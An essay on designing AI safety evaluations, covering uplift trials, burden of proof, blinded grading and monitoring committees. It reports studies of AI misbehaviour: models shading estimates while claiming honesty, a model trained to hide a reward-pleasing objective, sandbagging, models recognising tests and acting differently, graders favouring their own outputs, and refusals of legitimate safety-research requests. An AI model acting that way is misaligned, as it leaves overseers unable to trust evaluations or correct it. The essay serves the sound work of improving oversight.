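In many safety tests, a developer runs the model many times without human participants and counts how often it does something harmful, and the count is sometimes zero.

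If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 runs with no misbehaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. If people use the model a million times in similar situations, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 harmful responses. Bringing the limit down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs with no misbehaviour.

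The runs also have to be independent. If testers write ten scenarios and run each one 30 times, and the scenario entirely determines what the model does, they have only ten independent observations. The upper limit after 0 out of 10 is about 26%.

Even 30,000 clean runs don't show how a model behaves in situations that the testers didn't sample. A sample of ordinary conversations, for example, would almost certainly have missed the blackmail in Anthropic's experiment. The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial.

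### GPT-4 and biological threats

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early uplift trial, now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is far behind current models. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

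Each participant did five written research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from choosing an idea to releasing the agent. OpenAI measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how hard participants found each task. On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students.

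None of these differences was significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to allow for chance results. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, so correcting for all of them would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, the model's effect would then have to be more than 1.5 times as large for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only measure it assessed.

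The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought this footnote undermined the study. He argued that the statistical correction is for people who test many hypotheses without a clear one in mind, but this study had an obvious hypothesis, that the model makes people more accurate. He accused OpenAI of making a real effect look like no effect, though probably by accident.

Marcus is right that the correction guards against the wrong mistake, false positives. OpenAI partly agreed, writing that false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives when testing for danger. But OpenAI didn't name a primary outcome in its account. Choosing total accuracy after seeing that it gives a significant result is what prespecification is meant to prevent, even if the choice makes a company look worse. If OpenAI had registered total accuracy as its primary outcome, there would have been very little to dispute.

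Marcus also overstated some of his own evidence. He said experts were four times as likely to reach a high score on one task with GPT-4, but this was 4 people out of 25 compared with 1 out of 25. If GPT-4 had made no difference, chance would still have given its group at least four of those five high scores about 17% of the time. He also compared the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coins all landing the same way, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so one group could have done better on everything because it happened to contain better biologists.

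Others thought the study exaggerated the danger. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that participants only had to find information, and suggested that even a "mild uplift" in creating threats might be an overstatement.

In its summary, OpenAI said that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". "At most" implies an upper limit, which a non-significant result can't establish. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. It had limited the number of participants partly to avoid teaching more people about biological weapons, which is a good reason.

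### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off. Participants had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

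The registered primary outcome was completing all three. Hardly anyone managed it.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The AI group did slightly worse on the primary outcome.

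What this result excludes depends on whether the margin is stated as a ratio or in percentage points. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled people's chances. The same counts give a difference of −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −10 to 7. The trial therefore excludes an increase of 10 percentage points but not a doubling. Both margins sound reasonable, so a developer should choose one before seeing the data.

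The trial also had less statistical power than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a success rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

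If AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have failed to find a significant effect 27% of the time, compared with at least 95% of the time if AI had no effect. A non-significant result is therefore about 3.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it triples the odds, which makes the result fairly good evidence against a tripling. It is only about 1.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds, so it is weak evidence against a doubling. In both cases the evidence is a little stronger than these ratios, because the AI group actually did worse.

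The secondary results look more worrying but should be read more cautiously. The AI group's advantage in growing cells is significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions, and leaving out the others weakens the protection that random assignment gives against bias. Hong and colleagues also didn't correct for testing four separate tasks. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, which neither cell-growing result meets. They nevertheless write in their discussion that AI "did improve cell culture performance", a firmer conclusion than the main analysis supports. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, which is some further evidence for that conclusion.

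The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate successes, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. After seeing how few people had finished, the team ran a new analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, called the results a "positive trend" in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* That seems fair, provided that readers treat the trend as a reason for another trial and not as a finding.

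Experts had expected much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with good records. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of that size is reasonable after one null result about novices.

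Novices may also have been poor at getting help from the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The gap between groups was much larger in a study of computer-based tasks, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the trial with this study and concludes that the evidence is mixed. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025, so a developer can't use the trial to show that a new model is safe.

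### What the 2026 guidelines ask for

Following *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would have prevented much of the argument over GPT-4. The paper tells researchers to choose a single primary outcome in advance, or a combination of outcomes with fixed weights, and to state the smallest effect the trial can detect and the smallest that would matter in practice. Researchers who change the outcome after seeing data should report both versions. It also warns that a non-significant result doesn't show there is no effect.

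The guidelines advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate. At their strict significance threshold of 0.005, a trial needs roughly 170 to 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. OpenAI's trial had 25 per group. Comparing how much AI helps different kinds of people, such as experts and students, takes about four times as many participants as measuring the overall effect.

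The guidelines suggest that researchers "consider equivalence testing" when they expect a trial to find little or no effect. That suggestion is too weak when a developer wants to conclude that a model's uplift is below a dangerous level. The developer should have to state that level and show that the results rule out uplift at or above it.

The guidelines also ask researchers to disclose who paid, who made the decisions, and any support from companies whose products are being tested, including free access to models. Hong and colleagues disclosed that their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing biological catastrophes. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The forum might prefer a reassuring result, while Sentinel Bio might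 find an alarming one more useful. Neither had authority over the design, and the team made its last changes to the success criteria and the statistical test before it knew which results came from which group.

### Who has to prove what?

Developers still often treat a failure to find danger as a finding of safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by Reflection, an AI company, comparing how much its new model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial found no significant difference between the models. "Given the small sample n and presence of a significant outlier", Reflection wrote, it could "only conclude" that neither model offers material uplift. But a small sample and an outlier make the result inconclusive, so they are reasons not to draw that conclusion. Reflection did list the trial's limitations and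 used the trial as only one part of its assessment.

Amazon used the same burden of proof in a more careful study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The study counts uplift on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons, so a company can get an unwelcome result under this rule. But the rule also means that uncertainty about the other three kinds of weapon counts in the model's favour.

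Small samples can make an effect look larger or smaller than it is. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic's uplift estimates seemed to approach a doubling and then fell with Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic published them without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two views of who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, who later co-authored the laboratory trial, assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger before they do anything as drastic as pausing development, so he wants tests that would clearly persuade them. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti's view probably better predicts how governments behave. But the developer controls the model, knows most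 about it and profits from releasing it, so it seems fair for uncertainty to count against the developer.

The obvious objection is that no developer could meet this burden. Nobody can prove that a model will never help a terrorist, and the UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. If developers had to wait for proof, the world would lose the good that new models could do, including in medicine.

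Ruling out an uplift of a given size requires much less than proving that a model is harmless. Suppose a model gives no help, and the success rate without it is about as low as in the laboratory trial. A developer would then need roughly 130 people in each group for a 90% chance of excluding an uplift of 10 percentage points. If half of people could do the task without the model, each group would need about 525 people. Halving the margin to 5 points would quadruple either number. Such trials are large but possible, and their results would apply only to the task and the kind of people tested.

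Time is a more serious difficulty. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti writes that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. A team of four had worked on the trial for more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is very little for a large AI company, and he thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder.

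Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model in between. He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The plan would work only if a release can be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, but once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can keep a copy.

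Developers could bear the burden of proof without having to stop releases. A developer that can't rule out dangerous uplift could still release the model with the safeguards it would use if the model were dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. It would need a trial that rules out such uplift only if it wanted to remove the safeguards. This rule would be much harder on developers that publish weights, because users can remove the safeguards. Those developers would have to rule out the danger before release, and for some models they might not be able to.

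## What could be hidden from the people who grade an AI evaluation?

A developer can fix its endpoint, margin and sample size in advance and still get a biased result, because someone has to decide whether each transcript counts as dangerous. Clinical trials have the same problem when a doctor has to decide whether a patient is better, so in many trials the doctor isn't told which treatment the patient had.

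### Judging blind when others know

*Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven groups that researchers can blind, including patients, the doctors who treat them, the people who assess outcomes, the statisticians, and even whoever writes the paper. Blinding patients is easy if the drug and the placebo look the same. If one treatment is a pill and the other an injection, every patient can get both a pill and an injection, one of which is a dummy.

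Many trials can't hide the treatment from everyone, since a surgeon, for example, knows which operation they performed. Researchers can still blind the person who judges the result. Nurses can put the same large dressing on every patient so the assessor can't see where the surgeon cut, or researchers can send scans and recordings to someone who has never met the patient. This would be the easiest arrangement for AI developers to copy, because the engineers who run a model, like surgeons, usually know which one they are working with.

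Blinding the assessor doesn't help much if someone who knows the treatment prepares what she sees. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, give the example of a blinded panel that reads descriptions of what happened to each patient. If the researcher writing the descriptions knows the treatment, he may emphasize some details and downplay others, which will bias the panel. An engineer who chooses excerpts from a long transcript could bias a blinded grader in the same way.

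Even in medicine, researchers blind assessors less often than they could. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined 125 trials in which some people knew the treatment and someone had to judge the outcome. Researchers reported that the assessor was blind in only 26% of the trials, and in 51% they didn't report whether the assessor was blind. They reported blinding in 71% of trials where the assessor had no other role with the patients, but in only 24% where the assessor was a doctor or carer looking after them.

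### How large is the bias?

In some trials, a blinded and an unblinded assessor both judged the same outcomes. Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed such trials three times and, according to Monaghan and colleagues, found that unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by an average of 27% when the outcome was the time until an event, 36% when it was a yes-or-no judgement, and 68% when it was a score on a scale.

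*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reports the 36% as a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64. The odds of staying ill are the chance of staying ill divided by the chance of recovering. An odds ratio divides the odds with treatment by the odds without it, so it is below 1 if the treatment helps. The ratio of odds ratios is the unblinded assessors' odds ratio divided by the blinded assessors'. It is 1 if they agree about the treatment's effect and below 1 if the unblinded assessors saw more benefit.

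Suppose half of untreated patients stay ill, and blinded assessors find that 44% of treated patients do, an odds ratio of about 0.8. If the odds ratio from unblinded assessors is 0.64 times that, or about 0.5, they would report that 34% of treated patients stayed ill. The apparent benefit would grow from 6 percentage points to 16.

That figure applies to subjective outcomes and comes from a single review. When Page and colleagues combined four studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, or practically no bias. This is roughly as expected, since knowing the treatment hardly affects whether an assessor thinks a patient is dead. But the four studies compared different trials with each other, and those trials could have differed in many other ways.

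*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) later combined more studies and rated how much to trust each answer.

| Comparison, for yes-or-no outcomes | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with and without blinded assessors | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Low |
| The same, adjusted for other differences (one study) | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Very low |
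| Blinded and unblinded assessment within the same trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Moderate |

MetaBLIND, a large 2020 study, found no clear average effect of blinding. Pitre and colleagues point out that its results were too imprecise to exclude a bias in either direction. They also suggest that comparisons between trials may understate the effect of blinding, because researchers may take the most care to blind the trials that most need it.

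Comparisons within trials deserve the most weight because the treatment and the patients are the same. They suggest that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits, though probably by less than the early reviews implied. The bias may also depend on what assessors believe. In trials that compared giving a drug for an eye infection by mouth with giving it by drip, unblinded assessors seemed to favour the drip, the older method. The confidence interval just included no difference, so this could be chance.

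For an AI developer, the distinction between subjective and objective outcomes is probably more useful than any of these numbers. If a program checks whether a model reached a planted file, there is little reason to hide the model's name from anyone. But when experts score a plan for a biological weapon out of ten, or read a transcript and decide whether the model meant to deceive, hope or fear could easily affect their judgment.

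### What a developer could hide

| What to hide | From whom | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name and version | Graders | Going easy on the company's new model, or being hard on one with a bad reputation |
| Which participants had the model | Graders in an uplift trial | Seeing more or less danger in a plan because AI helped to write it |
| The threshold and the count so far | Graders | Treating a doubtful case differently because the release depends on it |
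| The true result | Analysts, until they have fixed the analysis | Choosing the analysis that gives the preferred answer |

In an uplift trial, participants know whether they have the model, but the people who grade their work don't need to. Participants could write their answers on a standard form, so that graders can't tell from the layout who had help from AI.

A company can publish its threshold and still keep graders from knowing how close the model is to it. Suppose the threshold is breaking into seven of 40 networks. A grader who knows that the model has already broken into six knows that the release may depend on how she grades a doubtful seventh. If she gets the attempts in random order and never sees the count, she can't tell which doubtful case could decide the release.

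One experiment suggests that it could be worth hiding the threshold from an AI grader. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that a good cause would get a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was each model's usual estimate, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 landed there about 90% of the time and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Claude models often revised their estimates until they reached the good side, while stating in their reasoning that the estimate was honest. The bet was artificial, but an AI grader that knew which score would delay a launch might adjust its scores in a similar way.

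Physicists hide the true result in a practice called blind analysis. Someone adds a secret number to the measurements or covers up the part of the data where a new particle would appear. The team settles every detail of its analysis, then uncovers the true result and accepts it.

AI evaluators could do the same by scrambling the labels for the new model and an old one until they have decided how to handle crashed runs and unreadable answers. That decision noticeably changed one result in the Gringras study. Analysts who notice a mistake after seeing the real labels can still correct it, as long as they publish both versions.

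Blinding could also have improved Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6. An interviewer who didn't know the original answers could have asked all sixteen people the same follow-up questions.

Elicitation is much harder to blind. Engineers have to see how well a model is doing to improve its prompts and tools, so they know when its score is getting uncomfortably high. A company has to control any resulting bias in other ways, such as by setting a minimum amount of elicitation work in advance.

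### Grading a masked batch

Suppose a company wants to know how often a new model deceived its user in 200 transcripts. A coordinator who won't do any grading adds 100 controls, which are transcripts of older models doing the same tasks. Experts have already agreed that 50 of the controls are honest and 50 are deceptive. Some of the deceptions should be subtle, because obvious ones would make the graders look more accurate than they are.

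The coordinator applies the same editing rules to every transcript to remove model names, dates and other clues. She gives each transcript a random code, shuffles all 300, and keeps the key to the codes where the graders can't see it. Two graders then read the whole batch separately, in different orders, using a written definition of deception. If they disagree, a third blinded grader decides. Nobody can change a verdict once the coordinator has opened the key.

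The result might look like this.

| Transcripts | Number | Flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Controls known to be deceptive | 50 | 45 |
| Controls known to be honest | 50 | 5 |
| New model | 200 | 36 |

The graders caught 90% of the known deceptions and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest transcripts. They flagged 36 of the new model's transcripts (18%), but some of those are probably false alarms. The earlier correction for grading errors, using the rates from the controls, gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. The best estimate is that the model was deceptive in about 20 transcripts.

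This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about zero to 22%. If the company had set its limit at 15%, it couldn't conclude that the model was below that limit. Most of the uncertainty comes from having so few honest controls. With 200 controls and the same false-alarm rate, the interval would shrink to between about 2% and 18%.

The controls would expose bias in either direction. Graders who are eager to find danger will flag too many of the honest controls, and graders who are eager for a launch will miss too many of the deceptive ones. They can't avoid this by being careful only with the controls, because they don't know which cases are controls.

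In trials of psychological treatments, blinding often fails when patients talk about their therapy. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, found that some teams ask assessors to report when they have learned a patient's treatment, and then give the next assessment to someone else. The teams in two trials recorded their interviews so that a new assessor could rate them again with clues about the treatment removed. People who evaluate AI already have transcripts, so they could do the same with little extra work.

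They could also test the blinding by asking graders to guess which model wrote each transcript. But a grader may guess "the new model" simply because a transcript looks safe and she expects the new model to be safe. Medical researchers also struggle to tell failed blinding from a hunch about the treatment, and Monaghan and colleagues note that the CONSORT guidelines no longer recommend such tests for this reason.

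Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, by having another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade 1,000 random transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. A researcher then followed up the transcripts that Sonnet had flagged, according to the passage of the system card quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Following up only flagged transcripts is reasonable if sandbagging is rare, but it can't show how many cases the grader missed. Adding known cases of sandbagging to the batch could show this.

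### Four teams and a planted objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind exercise. One group at the company gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four other teams, who weren't told what it was, tried to find it.

The objective was to please reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. The first group taught Haiku about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. It then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited flaws that it hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models. The group also trained Haiku never to admit why it behaved this way.

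The four teams knew nothing about this training. Three could examine both the model and a sample of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which did not have the data, failed. In the fastest team, one researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes with a tool that identifies concepts active inside a model. Anthropic later discovered that an ordinary search of the data for text about unwanted AI behaviour worked just as well.

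This result is encouraging, because people who didn't know the answer found it even though the model was trained to conceal it. The result is weaker evidence about how much having the training data helped the teams. If exactly one of the four teams was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance it would be the team without the data. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared, and notes that a small set of documents may not explain what is wrong with a real model.

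The exercise didn't test whether blinding reduces bias, because there was no unblinded team for comparison. The auditors also knew that something was wrong with the model, which gave them reason to keep looking. An auditor in an ordinary evaluation doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may hope there isn't. A better test of auditors' judgement would give some teams an altered model and others a normal one, without telling any team which it had, and would count false alarms as well as missed objectives.

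### When the grader is another AI

Developers often use AI models as graders because people can't read every transcript. Hiding the name of the model being graded from an AI grader is easy, but the grader may still favour its own work.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without being told which model had written which answer. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

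The researchers also had the models rank the answers to 200 of the questions with the names showing. The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The models were apparently responding to something in the answers themselves, perhaps the style or the kind of reasoning, so hiding the names would have done almost nothing to remove the bias.

A developer that looked only at scores could easily miss a model's bias toward its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other models gave them, but still ranked them 2.2 places higher than those models did, perhaps because it scored all answers harshly.

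Other researchers think earlier studies greatly exaggerated self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known papers and concluded that graders' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect. A model that often picks the wrong answer to a hard question will sometimes pick its own wrong answer without favouring it.

That is a good objection, but it probably can't explain all of the medical results. Random errors tend to move an answer towards the middle of a ranking. This could raise the two Qwen models' answers, which came last overall, but it would lower Claude Opus 5's, which came first. Opus 5 still ranked its own answers about one place higher than the other models did. But doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows which rankings were medically right.

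Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a test of whether Claude models favour transcripts attributed to Claude. Anthropic had the models score transcripts for safe behaviour from 0 to 10, and told them that either Claude or another company's model had written each one. A model that wasn't among the graders had actually written them all. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured the transcripts attributed to Claude by less than 0.2 points. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when the prompt reminded them that they were Claude.

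Every developer that uses AI graders should run this label-swap test, which takes little effort. But Anthropic acknowledges that the test can't show whether a grader recognises and favours its own writing, and the medical study suggests that this could be the larger problem. Sonnet 4.5 also graded the sandbagging check, where its favouritism could have affected the results if it could tell that the transcripts came from Claude.

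Betley and colleagues ran a similar test with AI agents, which open files and carry out tasks themselves. They gave each agent a spreadsheet with four answers to each question and asked it to pick the best. One model had written all four, but the spreadsheet attributed them at random to two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. An unbiased agent would have chosen each name 25% of the time.

Anthropic's agent and OpenAI's agent both preferred answers labelled with the name of a more capable model. On general questions, each also favoured answers labelled as coming from its own company's models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and answers labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time, while OpenAI's agent showed no such preference. Neither agent told the user that the names had affected its choices.

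Asking the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. Deleting the names from the file is therefore safer than asking a grader to ignore them.

Deleting names can't remove a grader's preference for familiar writing. A developer can reduce the resulting bias by using graders from several companies, as Ansari and colleagues recommend. Using an older model from the same company may not be enough, because in their study models ranked their own family's answers, including their own, about 1.3 places higher than models from other families did. Human-checked controls are still necessary because graders from different companies could all make the same mistake.

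### What masking can't hide

A human grader who has read thousands of Claude transcripts may also recognise the model by its style. The coordinator could have another AI rewrite every transcript in a neutral style, but this might remove the hesitation or odd phrasing that showed the model was hiding something. For some tests, it may be better to leave the style alone and accept that graders will sometimes know which model they are reading.

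Graders also need context to judge how serious an action is. The seriousness of deleting a file, for example, can depend on whether the user asked for it or had forbidden it. The coordinator should therefore leave in the instructions, tools and consequences, even if they offer some clues about the model.

Kahan and colleagues describe partial solutions from two medical trials that couldn't fully blind their assessors. In one, on internal bleeding, everyone at a hospital knew which treatment its patients were getting. The researchers therefore counted further bleeding only if doctors had directly seen it, and ignored less certain signs such as vomiting blood. They accepted that they might miss a few cases in patients too ill for the examination this required. An AI developer could similarly count an attack only if the model reached a particular file, though this would miss attacks that nearly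 worked.

The other trial was about fluid around the lungs, and its outcome was whether patients needed another drainage procedure. If an X-ray showed that fluid filled at least a third of the space, the patient's own doctor could order the procedure. In less clear cases, the doctor had to agree with a colleague who didn't know which treatment the patient had received, and a blinded chief investigator settled disagreements. A similar rule could work well for AI. The developer's staff could act immediately if a model broke out of its test environment, but would need a blinded grader's agreement before dismissing a doubtful transcript.

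The model can also discover that it is being tested, much as a patient can find out which treatment he is getting. Unlike the patient, the model may then change its behaviour to suit the test. When Betley and colleagues added a note saying that the giraffe question was an evaluation, the models' bias fell on average. A developer that saw only the lower bias could underestimate how biased the models are in normal use.

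Models often detect that they are being tested. *Section 4a* summarises part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. It reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural audits, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Researchers inferred this from activity inside the model, so graders who read only its written answers could have missed it.

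Flaws in a test can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected a test when a task seemed broken or impossible, such as when it had to use an empty database. Fixing such tasks would make the test fairer and harder to recognize. Anthropic has also run audits while suppressing a model's internal signals for being tested, which is about as close as anyone has come to blinding the model.

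AI models that help build evaluations may refuse to help disguise them. Opus 4.6 refused a user's request for software that would stop a model from noticing that it was being evaluated, partly on the grounds that the software would undermine safety testing. It refused 14% of a set of reasonable requests for help with safety research, down from about 60% for earlier models.

Developers can also test models on real work. Anthropic took 9,000 past coding requests from its own staff, reran them with Opus 4.6, and found no sabotage. Real requests give a model less reason to suspect a test, but ordinary coding may also give it very little reason to misbehave.

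## What would a data monitoring committee for an AI developer do?

Blinded graders can score transcripts fairly, but they don't decide what happens next. Someone who knows which model the scores belong to has to monitor them as they come in and decide whether the work should continue. In many large clinical trials, a data monitoring committee does this, and the company paying for the trial doesn't see the results the committee reviews.

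According to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, an expert group proposed data monitoring committees to the US National Heart Institute in 1967. The group thought the people who design and run a trial could not be expected to be fully objective about its early results. *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, advice to trial sponsors from the clinical-research company Advarra, says the 2024 draft is not final, so the 2006 version still applies. The draft mainly catches up with practice, since committees now oversee smaller trials and sometimes a whole series of trials of one drug.

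### From appointment to advice

The sponsor usually appoints the committee that monitors its trial, and the FDA relies on conflict-of-interest rules to keep the members independent. Most members are doctors who know the disease or people who know how to run trials, and at least one is a statistician. Apart from their fee, they should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and they shouldn't help to run the trial. The FDA also advises against choosing people known for strong views for or against the treatment.

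Before anyone analyses early results, and ideally before the first patient enrols, the members agree to a written charter. It sets out when they will meet, what data they will see, who may attend, what they may recommend, and how strong the evidence must be before they recommend stopping the trial. It also covers how the sponsor can remove a member or disband the committee, and how the sponsor will explain this to the FDA. Members can't redesign the trial once they have seen how the groups compare.

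An independent statistician, who has no vote, prepares the comparison of the treatment groups. Many meetings start with an open session, in which the sponsor and the investigators can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late data with the committee. The sponsor and the investigators then leave, and the committee and the statistician compare the groups in a closed session. The sponsor can't stay even if the treatments are labeled only A and B, because the FDA still counts such results as unblinded.

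Results are kept from the trial's staff because, if they knew the drug was doing badly, they might recruit healthier patients or rethink the analysis, perhaps without noticing why. The committee's members know which group received the drug, so a separate, blinded panel decides whether a particular patient had a heart attack.

The committee usually recommends that the trial continue as designed and tells the sponsor nothing more. It can also recommend a lower dose, a new warning to patients, a pause in recruitment, or an end to the trial. It gives the sponsor only as much data as the decision needs. The sponsor can reject the advice, but if the advice concerns serious, unexpected harm, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report that harm to the FDA. The FDA can also ask for the committee's records after the trial, and a company that overruled its committee will find it hard to claim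 that it wasn't warned.

### Why early looks need stronger evidence

Suppose a drug does nothing, and a committee tests for a difference five times at equal intervals, using the ordinary 5% level each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) it would be if each test used only new patients, because each test includes everyone from the earlier ones and so the results tend to agree.

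When statisticians analyze a trial's data more than once, they set stopping boundaries, which require stronger evidence at each look than a single analysis would. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

| Look | P-value needed to stop (Pocock) | P-value needed to stop (O'Brien–Fleming) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
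| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's method uses the same significance level at every analysis. The O'Brien–Fleming method makes it nearly impossible to stop at the first analysis but uses close to the ordinary significance level at the last, which suits trials where early results fluctuate. Committees usually accept weaker evidence to stop a trial because of harm than because the drug works.

With AI models, the error to worry about most is a false all-clear. Suppose an unsafe model passes a noisy test 20% of the time. The developer tests a version, it fails, and engineers adjust something and test again. If five versions are equally unsafe and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. To keep the overall chance at 20%, the developer would need a test that an unsafe model passes only 4.4% of the time. (The real figure for five similar versions is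 probably below 67%, because a version that shares its predecessor's faults will tend to fail in the same way.)

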